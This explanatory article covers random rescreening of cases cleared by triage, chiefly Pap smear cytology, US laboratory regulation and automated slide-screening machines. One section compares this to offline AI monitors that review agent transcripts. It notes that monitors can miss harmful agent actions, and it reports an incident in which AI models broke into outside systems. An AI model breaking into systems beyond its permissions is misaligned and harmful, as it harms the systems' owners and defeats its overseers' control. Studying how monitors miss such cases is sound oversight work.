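# Random rescreening of cases cleared by AI triage

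## Why the errors of triage are hard to see

Random rescreening is a check on triage, which sorts cases so that some go to a human reader and others get a lighter reading or no human reading. A second reader re-examines a random sample of the cases that the first screen, whether a person or a machine, passed as normal. Triage exists because abnormal cases are rare and there are too few expert readers to read every case.

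A screen can make two kinds of error, and usually only one is discovered. When it flags a normal case, a person reviews the case and finds nothing wrong. This false alarm takes some of the reviewer's time, but it can be counted. When the screen clears an abnormal case, the result is a missed case, or false negative. Nobody reads the cleared cases, so nobody corrects the error.

The imbalance affects how people judge a triage system. The people who run it deal with false alarms every day but don't see the cases it misses. If they make the screen less sensitive, false alarms and the readers' workload fall, but missed cases may double without changing any recorded figure.

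### The Pap smear

The Pap smear has the longest history of rereading cleared cases. George Papanicolaou and Herbert Traut first described the test, which looks for early signs of cervical cancer, in 1941. A clinician spreads cells from the cervix on a glass slide and sends it to a laboratory, where a cytotechnologist, a specialist trained to recognise abnormal cells, examines it field by field under a microscope. Slides that look abnormal go to a pathologist, the physician who makes the diagnosis. The laboratory reports most slides that look normal as negative without further review. Deaths from invasive cervical cancer had fallen by 70% since the test was introduced, according to *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

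A missed lesion can lead to a woman's death, though in most cases there is time for another test to find it. Nearly all cervical cancer starts with human papillomavirus (HPV), and Macios and Nowakowski (2022), in *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening*, put the time from infection to invasive cancer at 10 to 12 years or more in the great majority of cases. During that time, precursor lesions develop, which doctors can treat and some of which disappear by themselves. A lesion missed at one annual test will often still be there at the next. CDC calculates that a laboratory that misses a quarter of abnormal slides has a 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, chance of missing the same lesion at three annual tests in a row.

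That calculation assumes that the three misses are independent, but for some lesions they are not. The tests can all miss a growth high in the cervical canal because clinicians have trouble collecting cells there. Adenocarcinoma, the less common of the two main types of cervical cancer, often grows in that area. Macios and Nowakowski cite a study in which the risk of a false negative, relative to a correct positive, was over three times as high for women who later had adenocarcinoma as for women with squamous cancer, the other main type.

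Misreading is also only part of what goes wrong in screening. *New Tests for Cervical Cancer Screening* reproduces an estimate by Sawaya and Grimes that screening failures affect about 12,560 women a year in the United States. Half of these women had not been screened at all. Errors in taking or interpreting the sample accounted for 30%.

### Misses in the sample and misses in the laboratory

A Pap smear can miss a lesion when the sample is taken or when the laboratory examines it. In a sampling miss, none of the lesion's cells are on the slide, because the lesion was small or out of reach or the clinician's technique was poor. In a laboratory miss, abnormal cells are on the slide but the laboratory fails to identify them. There may be only a few of them, blood or inflammation may hide them, or the screener's attention may lapse.

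Rereading a slide can reveal only abnormalities that the laboratory missed. If the slide contains no abnormal cells, a second reader will agree with the first, and both will have read it correctly. CDC notes that laboratory staff cannot tell from such a slide whether the woman is healthy or the clinician failed to sample the lesion.

It is uncertain what share of misses comes from sampling and what share from detection errors in the laboratory. In an evidence summary from the late 1990s, the US Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) attributed about two-thirds of false negatives to sampling and one-third to laboratory detection. If those figures are right, a laboratory that reread every negative slide perfectly would still leave most false negatives uncorrected.

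A Polish audit suggests that the laboratory accounts for a larger share. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, matched some three million screening smears from 2010–2013 against the national cancer registry. They found 613 negative smears from women diagnosed with cancer within the next 42 months. Three senior pathologists then reread 374 of these slides, mixed with ordinary ones. At least two of the three called 54.6% of the 374 abnormal, 24.3% normal and 12.6% unsatisfactory (too poor to judge). They reached no majority on the remaining 8.6%.

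The 54.6% probably overstates the laboratories' failures. The pathologists knew what the audit was about, and they also found abnormalities on 23.9% of the ordinary slides that laboratories had passed as normal, so some of their verdicts must reflect a readiness to find abnormalities. Earlier studies do not settle the matter, because in those that Macios and Nowakowski collected, reviewers reclassified anywhere from under 5% to over 60% of such slides as abnormal.

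The audit also suggests how slowly misses surface when they are found only after patients fall ill. The rereading took place between 2018 and 2021, up to a decade after the smears. By then some laboratories had lawfully destroyed their negative slides, and Macios and colleagues could analyse only 61% of the smears they had identified.

### Two measures of what a screen misses

Two different fractions describe how often a screen misses cases, and they give very different impressions of the same laboratory. CDC offers an example with round numbers. A laboratory screens 1,000 slides and finds 20 positive. Rereaders then go through the other 980 and find five more. The example leaves out false alarms and treats the rereaders as infallible, which gives this table:

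| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at first screening | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Cleared at first screening | 5 | 975 | 980 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the number of missed cases divided by the number of all abnormal cases, whether the first screen caught or missed them. Here it is 5/25, or 20%. The missed share of cleared cases, also called the false omission rate, is the number of missed cases divided by the number of all cleared cases. Here it is 5/980, or about 0.5%.

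Each figure answers a question that somebody might reasonably ask. A woman with abnormal cells on her slide had one chance in five of a wrong report. A woman who holds a negative report, and knows nothing else, has one chance in 196 that it is wrong. Only the miss rate describes how well the laboratory finds what it is looking for, since the missed share depends heavily on how common abnormal slides are:

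missed share = miss rate × (abnormal cases ÷ all cases) ÷ (cleared cases ÷ all cases)

In the example, this is 0.20 × 0.025 ÷ 0.98, or 0.0051. When abnormal cases are rare, the result is small no matter how bad the screen is. Suppose the laboratory had cleared all 1,000 slides without looking at them. It would have missed all 25 abnormal slides, a miss rate of 100%, yet 97.5% of its negative reports would have been correct.

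CDC takes 5% as the lowest miss rate that manual screening can achieve, and suggests that a rate above 20% may warrant investigation. If 25 slides in 1,000 are abnormal, a 5% miss rate means that about 0.13% of cleared slides are abnormal, and a 20% miss rate means that about 0.5% are. An excellent laboratory and a suspect one therefore differ by roughly four missed slides per thousand cleared.

Since both fractions have the same numerator, and authors have used the name "false negative rate" for either, mix-ups are common. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review of rescreening studies, found published rates from under 1% to 93%, partly because some authors had really reported the missed share. Two of the studies in it show how far this can mislead. Yobs and colleagues, with 19,474 consecutive smears from two university medical centres, had a missed share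 of 2.0% and a miss rate of 30%. Tabbara and Sidawy, with a random sample of 2,124 at a university laboratory, had a missed share of 0.2% and a miss rate of 1.6%. Anyone who set the 2.0% from the first study beside the 1.6% from the second would take the laboratories for near equals. (The 1.6% is itself suspiciously good. It lies well below CDC's achievable minimum, so the rereading may have overlooked cases too.)

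Other differences widen the published range. Some authors count a slide as missed only if the rereader finds a definite lesion, while others also count it if the rereader finds cells of uncertain significance. In one study that CDC lists, this choice moves the miss rate from 9.4% to 25%. Some authors reread only slides from women later found to have serious disease, and misses are bound to be frequent in that group.

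A high percentage of correct reports can also hide a high miss rate. In 1993 federal inspectors found substantial deficiencies at a hospital laboratory in Rhode Island. The hospital temporarily closed the laboratory and had almost 30,000 slides reread, and the original report was right for 99.4% of them. CDC cites this as evidence that rereading everything is rarely productive. That is a fair point about cost, but the percentage doesn't show what share of abnormal cases the laboratory missed. The remaining 0.6% is about 180 slides. If all of these were missed cases, the laboratory's miss rate would be 9% had it correctly found 1,800 others, or 50% had it found only 180.

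### The same problem with AI monitors

Some AI companies now sort the work of their AI agents in much the same way. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code, and its work leaves a transcript, a record of what it was asked, what it wrote and what it did. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes an arrangement in which a second model, the monitor, reads transcripts after the event and flags suspicious ones for people to examine. If an agent did something harmful and the monitor flagged nothing, the transcript is among those cleared. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. Sampling misses also occur here, and rereading cleared transcripts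 cannot find them because they were never screened. In 2026 Anthropic searched its transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, but it overlooked a set of transcripts that belonged in the search and found a further incident only while gathering material for an outside evaluator. A miss is worse here than in medical screening in one respect, because a lesion is usually still there at the next test, whereas an agent's action is already complete when the monitor reads about it.

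### What rereading at random can do

The most obvious use of rescreening is to catch missed cases while there is still time to act on them, but a random sample is an inefficient way to do this. A laboratory that rereads a tenth of its cleared slides, the minimum under US law, can expect a random sample to contain about a tenth of its missed cases. In CDC's example, the laboratory would reread 98 slides to find, on average, half a missed case. A laboratory that only wanted to catch missed cases would do better to choose the slides of women at high risk.

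Random sampling is much better suited to measuring misses than hand-picking cases. If each cleared case has a known chance of being drawn, a laboratory can use the misses in the sample to estimate the total. Suppose a large laboratory finds 2,000 abnormal slides and clears 98,000, then rereads 9,800 of the cleared slides at random and finds 50 missed cases. It can estimate that it missed about 500 cases, for a miss rate of 500/2,500, or 20%. The rereading doesn't directly help the roughly 450 women whose abnormal slides were missed and not reread, but it lets the laboratory estimate their number. A hand-picked sample can't provide such an estimate. CDC says that focused review helps find weak spots, such as a particular screener, but that only random rescreening lets a laboratory calculate its miss rate or compare itself with others.

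The same arithmetic also works for retesting patients. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests*, a British paper from 1974, describes how the Christie Hospital in Manchester retested a sample of women three months after a negative result, assuming that little would have changed. Staff then used the number of positives in the sample to estimate the number among all women with negative results. A new smear can reveal sampling misses, which rescreening the old slide cannot, but the hospital has to call back healthy women to take it.

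Rescreening may also keep the first screeners attentive, though the evidence for this is indirect. People overlook things that they seldom find. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when 50% of cases contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports the same pattern in breast screening, where readers missed cancers among mostly healthy cases that readers found when half the cases had cancer. Knowing that any cleared slide may be read again gives screeners a reason to stay careful, but that may not be enough. One more direct remedy is to mix cases known to be abnormal with the ordinary ones, but according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* this did no better than having two people read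 every case. Rarity is also a bigger problem for the rescreener than for the first reader. In CDC's example, 2.5% of the slides are abnormal at the first reading and only 0.5% of those left for the second, so the rescreener, whose findings determine the measured miss rate, works under the conditions in which people miss most.

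## What US law requires of laboratories that clear Pap smears

Federal law requires US laboratories to reread at least a tenth of the Pap smears that their staff clear. It also limits how many slides a person may read in a day and requires laboratories to reread a patient's old slides when she is found to have a serious lesion. Most of these rules date from when people read every slide, so it is less clear how they apply to slides that only a machine has cleared.

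### How the rule arose

In February 1987 the Wall Street Journal published an article by Walt Bogdanich on errors in medical laboratories. It opened with the death from cancer of a 34-year-old mother of two, according to *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs*, a Heritage Foundation critique of the regulation that followed. IRE, an association of investigative journalists, says in a summary that Bogdanich found incompetence in "laboratory sweatshops" and reported that about one in four cases of cancer went undetected. The Pulitzer Prizes honoured the series in 1988.

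At congressional hearings, witnesses blamed overworked and unqualified staff for wrong Pap results that could be fatal, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1988). On 31 October 1988 Congress passed the *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (CLIA). The law covers nearly every laboratory that tests human specimens and sets separate requirements for cytology, the examination of cells. It required the government to set a maximum number of slides per person per day, arrange periodic inspections and issue "criteria for requiring rescreening". Its examples of such criteria are random rescreening of specimens judged benign, focused rescreening in high-risk groups, and rescreening of a patient's earlier specimens after an abnormal result.

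Congress put no percentages in the law and left the numbers to the Department of Health and Human Services, which issued cytology rules in March 1990, before the other regulations. The final regulations followed on 28 February 1992 and took effect that September, according to CDC's *Regulations for Implementing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992).

Three professional bodies, including the College of American Pathologists, opposed the law. Reason's *A Woman's Worry* reports that cytologists blamed the fatal errors on "Pap mills" that no professional body had accredited, and argued that the government could simply have made such laboratories seek accreditation. The magazine also warned about prices, noting that the average cost of a Pap test in New York had risen from $10 to $30 since the state introduced similar rules in 1988. It is hard to tell how much of that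 increase came from rereading slides, because the rules covered much else and the magazine gives no figures from a state without them.

### The 10% sample

Under section 493.1274 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory must rescreen slides from at least 10% of the gynaecological cases that its cytotechnologists or cytology supervisors interpreted as negative. A technical supervisor, who is a pathologist, must confirm every slide that seems to show an abnormality, as well as those with only reactive or reparative changes. eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, part of the government's online edition of the code, gives the text as it stood in August 2026.

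The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces the regulation and tells inspectors how to apply it in a manual, last revised in *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix C* (2024). A laboratory that rescreens a case must reread all of its slides. CMS exempts laboratories from rescreening if they employ only pathologists qualified as technical supervisors, including laboratories with a single pathologist, who would have no colleague to reread the slides. Exempt laboratories must still look for errors in other ways, such as comparing smears with biopsies and reviewing earlier negative smears.

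The regulation is not entirely clear about whether the 10% applies to each cytotechnologist or to the laboratory as a whole. If it applied only to the laboratory's total, a laboratory could reread many of one person's slides and hardly any of another's. CDC's 1992 summary and the College of American Pathologists' accreditation rule both describe a sample from each cytotechnologist. That reading fits the rest of the regulation's section better, because the laboratory must also use the results to evaluate individuals.

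The laboratory must choose the cases it rescreens at random from its "total caseload", and must include cases from women with a higher than average chance of cervical cancer. The random cases help the laboratory measure how many abnormal smears it misses. Including high-risk cases helps it catch more of them.

Combining randomly chosen slides and slides from high-risk women in one sample can distort the measured miss rate. Suppose a laboratory has cleared 980 slides, 50 of them from high-risk women. A random sample of 98 would contain about five high-risk slides. If the laboratory replaces 20 ordinary slides in the sample with 20 more from high-risk women, it will probably find more missed cases. But it will overestimate its miss rate if it treats the sample as typical. CMS requires laboratories to have criteria that bring high-risk patients into the sample "when possible", but it doesn't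 specify how many.

The accreditation rule has recently widened the high-risk group. Some women now have an HPV test first, and the laboratory examines a smear only if the test finds the virus. CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, reports that the 10% sample should now include negative smears from these women. It also says that some laboratories already reread every negative smear from a woman who tested positive for HPV at the same time.

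CMS also says that the selection procedure should keep screeners from knowing which slides the laboratory will choose. Otherwise they could take more care with those slides, and the sample would make their work look better than it was. Screeners could easily work out a fixed pattern, such as every tenth slide.

The person who rereads the slides must be a technical supervisor, a cytology general supervisor or a cytotechnologist with a supervisor's experience, which means three years of work within the preceding ten, according to CDC's 1992 summary. This requirement makes it less likely that an inexperienced reader will repeat the first reader's mistakes, but it doesn't make the second reading independent. The sample consists of negatives, and the regulation doesn't require laboratories to mix in abnormal slides, so the second reader usually knows that a colleague found nothing abnormal.

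The laboratory must finish the second reading of the selected cases before it reports their results. If the rereader finds a missed lesion, the laboratory can correct the result before the woman receives it. The laboratory therefore has to select cases continually. It can't satisfy the rule with a yearly audit of stored slides, because those results have already been reported.

### What laboratories must do with the results

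Laboratories must record every initial examination and every rescreening result. Each year they must also count the cases they examined, the specimens of each type and the diagnoses they reported. They must also count serious diagnoses for which a biopsy was available, disagreements between smear and biopsy, and negatives that rescreening reclassified as at least a low-grade lesion. The last count excludes slides that the second reader considers uncertain.

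Section 493.1274 does not require laboratories to calculate a miss rate, nor does it set a maximum. The yearly count of reclassified negatives is not enough to calculate one, because it covers "any rescreen", which includes both the random sample and lookbacks. If a laboratory counts 30 reclassified slides and all of them came from a 10% random sample, it probably missed about 300 cases that year. If only five came from the sample and 25 from lookbacks, the estimate falls to about 50. The laboratory can separate the two groups using its rescreening records, but CMS requires it to keep these for only two years. It must keep the slides for five.

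The laboratory must also compare each screener's case reviews with its overall statistics, explain any differences and take corrective action where appropriate. This comparison can reveal a screener who misses far more than colleagues do. It is less useful when the whole laboratory performs badly, because nobody stands out.

No one may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, however many laboratories they work for. They must spread these over at least eight hours, which leaves an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who spends four hours at the microscope may examine up to 50. According to CDC, the limits are meant to prevent mistakes from fatigue or haste, which was also a theme of the 1988 hearings.

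The cap is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target. The technical supervisor also sets a personal limit for each screener, based on the results of the 10% review and on how often the supervisor agrees with the screener's abnormal findings. The supervisor must reassess this limit at least every six months. A screener found to have missed many cases may therefore have to read fewer slides a day.

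When a cytotechnologist or general supervisor rereads slides for the 10% sample, CMS counts them towards that person's daily slide limit. Ten screeners at the limit would read 1,000 slides a day. If they cleared 980, the 10% sample would be 98 slides, almost a full day's work for an eleventh person.

When a patient has a high-grade lesion, adenocarcinoma or another cancer, the laboratory must do a lookback, rereading all her negative specimens from the previous five years that it still has. If it finds a significant discrepancy that affects her current care, it must notify her physician and issue an amended report. This requirement is narrower than the example in the 1988 law, which had no five-year limit and would have required a lookback after any abnormal result. A lookback can also show the laboratory where its screeners make mistakes, but it cannot be used to calculate a miss rate because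 the specimens are not chosen at random.

Laboratories must compare their most serious smear diagnoses with any biopsy they have on file and find the cause of any disagreement. They must also check smears against what they know about the patient. CMS gives the example of a smear that looks postmenopausal but is labeled with the name of a 21-year-old who menstruated two weeks earlier. The laboratory must resolve the contradiction, which re-examining the cells alone might not reveal.

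The regulations also provide for an annual proficiency test of each person who reads Pap smears. As CDC described it in 1992, the person has two hours to classify ten slides and fails if they call even one high-grade lesion or cancer negative. After a second failure, the laboratory must provide remedial training and re-examine every gynaecological slide the person reads from then on, which in effect raises the 10% sample to 100% for that person.

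Examiners usually announce the test in advance, so it measures how well people read slides when they know they are being watched, whereas the random sample measures their ordinary work. As late as 1997, only Maryland had an approved testing programme, and CDC noted that nobody had yet established whether annual tests could identify poor screeners.

### Inspection from outside

Laboratories do all the rereading described so far themselves, so the government also has them inspected. In 1997, CDC reported that the United States had 3,700 registered cytology laboratories. Either a state agency acting for the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA, now CMS) or an approved accreditation or state programme inspected each laboratory at least every two years. Accreditation programmes covered 74% of laboratories. HCFA checked the accreditation and state programmes by inspecting about 5% of their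 laboratories each year.

HCFA also hired a contractor for specialised surveys, in which outside cytotechnologists reread slides. It chose some laboratories at random and others because of complaints or doubtful findings at an earlier inspection. The contractor reread at least 0.1% of a laboratory's yearly volume, and at least 100 specimens. The specimens were chosen at random, but they had to include both flagged and cleared cases, and work by every cytotechnologist and pathologist in the laboratory. The surveys therefore checked pathologists' readings that the laboratory's own 10% sample might miss.

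These samples were too small to measure a miss rate. The minimum of 100 specimens applied to any laboratory that handled up to 100,000 a year. In the laboratory in CDC's example, about 0.5% of cleared slides are missed cases, so inspectors who reread 100 cleared slides have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. In an excellent laboratory, where the rate is 0.13%, the chance is about 12%. Finding no missed cases, or just one, is therefore weak evidence of how well a laboratory reads slides.

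HCFA could extend a survey when the first results looked worrying. If the contractor found a lesion or cancer on a slide that the laboratory had cleared, for example, HCFA could ask for more rereading and have the contractor's pathologist travel to the laboratory to oversee it. The contractor then reported to HCFA, which alone decided on sanctions. CDC gives these results:

| Fiscal years | Laboratories surveyed | Condition-level deficiencies | Certificate limited, suspended or revoked | Removed from Medicare |
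|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–1990 | 41 | 18 (43.9%) | not applicable | 5 (12.2%) |
| 1991–1992 | 41 | 19 (46.3%) | not applicable | 3 (7.3%) |
| 1993–1994 | 72 | 30 (41.7%) | 8 (11.1%) | 8 (11.1%) |
| 1995–1996 | 109 | 41 (37.6%) | 4 (3.7%) | 4 (3.7%) |

HCFA sanctioned between 7.3% and 22.2% of the cytology laboratories surveyed in each two-year period, according to CDC's table. CDC's text describes these figures as shares of cytology laboratories in each fiscal year, but only a small minority of laboratories were surveyed. The highest figure appears to add the eight laboratories that had their certificates restricted in 1993–1994 to the eight that lost access to Medicare. If these were the same eight, the correct figure for that period is 11.1%. Because some surveys followed complaints, even the corrected shares are weak evidence about laboratories in general.

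Between 1992 and 1994, HCFA closed ten cytology laboratories that it considered a threat to public health, less than 1% of those with a certificate. Other laboratories received lighter penalties, such as a compulsory plan of correction, on-site monitoring or a fine. The U.S. Code's *Certification of laboratories* caps fines at $10,000 per violation or per day of substantial noncompliance. The Gray Sheet's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* reports that in one of the first two cases under the new law, HCFA barred a pathology laboratory in Bloomington, Illinois, from cytology testing for deficiencies in its Pap smear work.

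### Slides that only a machine has cleared

Some screening devices direct a person to parts of a slide, and others clear a share of the slides without human review. The 10% rule applies as usual when a cytotechnologist makes the final reading with a machine's help, because a qualified person has interpreted the case. It is much less certain that the rule covers slides that no person examines.

The 10% rescreening requirement covers cases "interpreted by individuals" with certain qualifications. A machine is not an individual, so on a literal reading a laboratory need not include machine-cleared slides in its random sample. This is an inference, because section 493.1274 does not expressly exempt or include these slides.

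The wording of the lookback rule supports the inference. After a serious diagnosis, the laboratory must reread "all normal or negative gynecologic specimens" from the previous five years, regardless of who or what cleared them. The random rescreening rule would probably have used similar wording if it were meant to cover every negative. A slide that only a machine has cleared may therefore have no chance of random rescreening, but the laboratory must reread it if the woman later has cancer.

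Three passages give some support to the opposite view, but none settles the matter. The regulation has laboratories draw their sample from the "total caseload", but this explains how to select cases for a review that the regulation has already limited to individuals' readings. The law refers to random rescreening of benign specimens without mentioning who examined them, though only as an example of what the government might require. In its advice on record-keeping, CMS requires proof that laboratories have rescreened "ten percent of the negative cases", without limiting this to human readings. That wording looks like shorthand for a duty that CMS sets out in full elsewhere.

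Paragraph (g) of the regulation covers machines directly, but it doesn't resolve the question either. A laboratory that uses an automated or semi-automated device must follow the manufacturer's instructions and "meet the applicable requirements of this subpart K". Subpart K includes the 10% rule, but it is disputed whether that rule is "applicable" to slides cleared by a machine.

The December 2024 guidance adds little. Where a device removes slides from the workload, CMS has inspectors ask how the laboratory ensures that it archives the correct ones, but not whether anyone rereads a sample. CMS also allows a daily limit above 100 slides for devices that show a person only part of each slide, if the manufacturer's product insert states the higher limit. On accreditation, CAP Today describes rescreening a sample of each cytotechnologist's negatives, which again ties the duty to a person's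 work. It does not discuss slides that only a machine has cleared.

Other parts of subpart K apply to laboratory test systems in general. In the eCFR text, a laboratory that introduces an approved system must first show that it can match the manufacturer's performance figures. It must then have control procedures that detect immediate errors and monitor accuracy over time. These rules presumably cover screening machines, but they do not require rescreening a random sample of the slides a machine clears.

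The gap may simply reflect when the rules were written. In 1992 the workload rules covered people who examined slides by "a nonautomated microscopic technique", and in 1997 CDC still described computer-assisted rescreening as recently approved. But regulators have had time to close the gap. The present section dates from 2003, and the department amended it in 2023 without extending the 10% duty to machine-cleared slides.

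The two interpretations of the rule affect whether a laboratory can learn how many cases the machine missed. Suppose a laboratory clears 980 slides, 200 of them by machine alone. If the rule covers all negatives, the laboratory rereads 98 slides, including on average 20 that only the machine cleared. If the rule covers only negatives read by a person, the laboratory rereads 78 slides, none of them from the machine's 200, and cannot tell from the results how many cases the machine missed. Under this second interpretation, random rescreening of the machine's slides depends on the manufacturer's instructions and on what the laboratory chooses to do.

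## What screening machines clear, and who checks it

Laboratories have used Pap screening machines to choose which cleared slides a second person rereads, to clear slides that nobody then reads, and to choose which parts of a slide a person looks at. Each use leaves missed cases in a different place, so a check that works for one machine can be useless for another. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether US laboratories may use such devices, has approved machines for all three uses.

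### Choosing which cleared slides to reread

The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database lists 29 September 1995 as the approval date for NeoPath's AutoPap 300 QC. Cytotechnologists read every slide first. The machine then scanned the slides they had called negative and picked some for a second person to reread. A rival machine, PAPNET, also worked only on slides that people had already cleared. As of December 1997, the FDA allowed neither machine to do the first reading, according to MMWR's *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*.

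Both manufacturers presented results in March 1996 to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee (CLIAC), which advises the US government on laboratory rules. CLIAC's *Summary Report* (1996) says that in an evaluation of 12,000 slides, AutoPap detected 34% of all missed cases and more than half of those with a low-grade lesion or worse. The evaluation compared the machine with people rereading every negative slide.

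Whether 34% is a good result depends on how many slides the machine selects. If it selects a tenth of them, it finds over three times as many missed cases as a random tenth would. If it selects a third, a random third would find about as many.

NeoPath's presenter, Tom Anderson, asked the committee to consider changing the 10% rule. His wording would have required laboratories to reread negative cases selected by an approved device "or at random from the total caseload". Because of the "or", laboratories could have used machine selection instead of the random sample.

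Replacing the random tenth with slides picked by a machine would have helped some patients, but laboratories would have lost a reliable estimate of their miss rate. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 500 missed cases among 98,000 cleared slides, a random tenth contains about 50 of them, which is enough to estimate the total. If a machine picks the same number of slides and they include 34% of the missed cases, the laboratory finds 170, and 120 more women get a corrected report. To estimate the total, however, the laboratory must divide 170 by 0.34, a figure that comes from other laboratories' slides. If the machine picks out only 20% of the missed cases on this laboratory's slides, the laboratory finds 100, divides by 0.34 and concludes that it missed 294 instead of 500, so it would mistake the machine's failure for better reading by its staff.

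If the software tends to give low ranks to slides with small, pale abnormal cells, a second reader will not find them by rereading more of the highest-ranked slides. Only a sample that includes low-ranked slides can show how many such cases were missed.

The committee did not take up the proposal at the meeting. Its chairman said that changing the regulation would be slow and laborious, and promised to get Anderson's statement in writing for later review. A representative of the device manufacturers' association supported the change, complaining that the government had taken an extra five months to decide whether AutoPap complied with the laboratory rules. The regulation still requires a random element.

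With PAPNET, a laboratory instead shipped its negative slides to a regional centre, where the machine scanned each slide and stored its 128 most suspicious images. The slides and images came back after three to five working days. A cytotechnologist looked through the images and put the slide under the microscope if anything seemed abnormal. The display arranged the images by their position on the slide, so that the machine's ranking would not influence the reader. In the trials, cytotechnologists selected about a quarter of the ordinary slides for microscope review.

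According to the manufacturer, PAPNET revealed abnormalities in more than 4.8% of the smears that laboratories had passed as normal. That is over nine times the missed share in CDC's example. The definition of "abnormal" may explain much of the gap, since one committee member said that cells of uncertain significance made up a large part of the false negatives. Other members were troubled that the trials of both machines implied miss rates of 20–25%, and wanted these figures linked to patient outcomes. One also objected to the manufacturer's prediction that PAPNET would find more abnormal smears than people, because it was based on a comparison with the routine 10% sample rather than with people rereading every slide.

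With PAPNET, a person views 128 images from every slide, so a case can still be missed because the reader misjudged abnormal cells in those images or because the abnormal cells were elsewhere on the slide. A colleague who reviews the same images can find only the misjudged cases. To find the others, someone has to read a random sample of slides in full under the microscope.

Neither machine lasted. NeoPath merged with another company in the field, and the merged company replaced AutoPap 300 QC with a machine that did the first screening.

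### Clearing slides that nobody reads

NeoPath applied for permission to use AutoPap in this way in June 1996. An FDA advisory panel rejected the application that September, according to Medtech Insight's *In Brief*. The company returned the following August with results from about 31,500 slides, and the FDA approved the AutoPap Primary Screening System on 5 May 1998.

The new study was prospective, with laboratories running the machine on incoming slides as they would in practice. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that the study covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, and that screening with AutoPap produced fewer false negatives and fewer false alarms than current practice. These results cover the whole process, including the work of people who read the slides that AutoPap did not clear. If the machine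 helped those people find more lesions, that gain could outweigh the lesions missed on slides that nobody read, so the overall figures cannot show how many abnormal slides the machine cleared.

The machine, later renamed FocalPoint, ranks slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells. It labels up to 25% of them "no further review", which the laboratory can report as negative and file without anyone looking at them. It also selects at least 15% of slides for a second manual reading, according to the FDA record reproduced in beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*. In a batch of 1,000 slides, the machine might clear 250, people would read the other 750, and a second person would reread at least 150 of those.

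The second reading checks the people who did the first manual reading, not the machine. Only slides that have had a first manual reading can get a second, so the 150 include none of the 250 slides that only the machine cleared. The machine also chooses the 150 from the slides it ranks as most suspicious. If it ranked an abnormal slide very low, that slide would get neither reading.

The FDA did not permit laboratories to use the machine on slides they had designated as high risk. This limits the harm from the machine's mistakes but does not make it better at detecting abnormal slides. Suppose it clears 5% of all abnormal slides. It would then clear one abnormal slide among 1,000 ordinary slides if 20 were abnormal, but ten among 1,000 high-risk slides if 200 were abnormal. The protection depends on the laboratory knowing the patient's history. If the clinician leaves an earlier abnormal result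 off the request form, the machine may clear the patient's slide.

### Independent tests of "no further review"

MAVARIC, a trial in the British National Health Service, independently tested machine clearance by comparing machine-assisted with manual reading at a laboratory in Manchester. The trial report, *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), also summarises earlier studies. In one, Bulgaresi and colleagues gave a rapid review to 24,503 slides that AutoPap had marked "no further review". They found 31 that needed follow-up and estimated that 99.99% of the machine's negative results were correct. However, only about half of the women asked to have a repeat smear did so. The estimate also concerns the missed share (the fraction of cleared slides that are abnormal), so it reveals little about the miss rate (the fraction of abnormal slides that are cleared).

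Troni and colleagues instead waited for the women's next smear. They followed 33,646 women with a negative result, some screened with AutoPap and some by people alone, and 30,658 came back. The next smears led to about as many serious lesions being found in one group as in the other. A new smear can also reveal lesions that the first sample missed. But the AutoPap group included women whose slides had been read by people, so the comparison only indirectly tested the slides cleared by machine alone.

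MAVARIC came closer to testing those slides directly. Between 2006 and 2009, the laboratory randomly assigned 72,837 samples either to manual reading alone or to both machine-assisted and manual reading. For the 48,271 samples in the second group, a screener first read the slide with a machine's help and left no ink marks on it. Staff then returned the slide to the ordinary workflow, where another screener usually read it by hand without knowing it had been read before. Doctors acted on the worse of the two results. They sent women for colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, if they had serious abnormalities, or milder ones and a positive HPV test. About half of the double-read slides went through FocalPoint.

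Because people read every slide by hand regardless of its rank, the trial could find lesions on slides that FocalPoint would have cleared. The researchers retrieved rankings for 20,882 slides and counted cases of CIN2+, meaning precancerous changes serious enough to treat, or cancer:

| FocalPoint's ranking | Slides | Women with CIN2+ | Per 1,000 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further review | 4,569 | 10 | 2.2 |
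| Lowest fifth of the rest | 3,474 | 18 | 5.2 |
| Second-lowest fifth | 3,303 | 18 | 5.4 |
| Middle fifth | 3,270 | 29 | 8.9 |
| Second-highest fifth | 3,238 | 41 | 12.7 |
| Highest fifth | 3,028 | 205 | 67.7 |
| Total | 20,882 | 321 | 15.4 |

FocalPoint would have cleared 22% of the slides, which contained 10 of the 321 known lesions (3.1%). A random 22% would have contained about 70, so the ranking is clearly better than chance. The table also shows that clearing the next fifth would have raised the number of missed lesions from 10 to 28.

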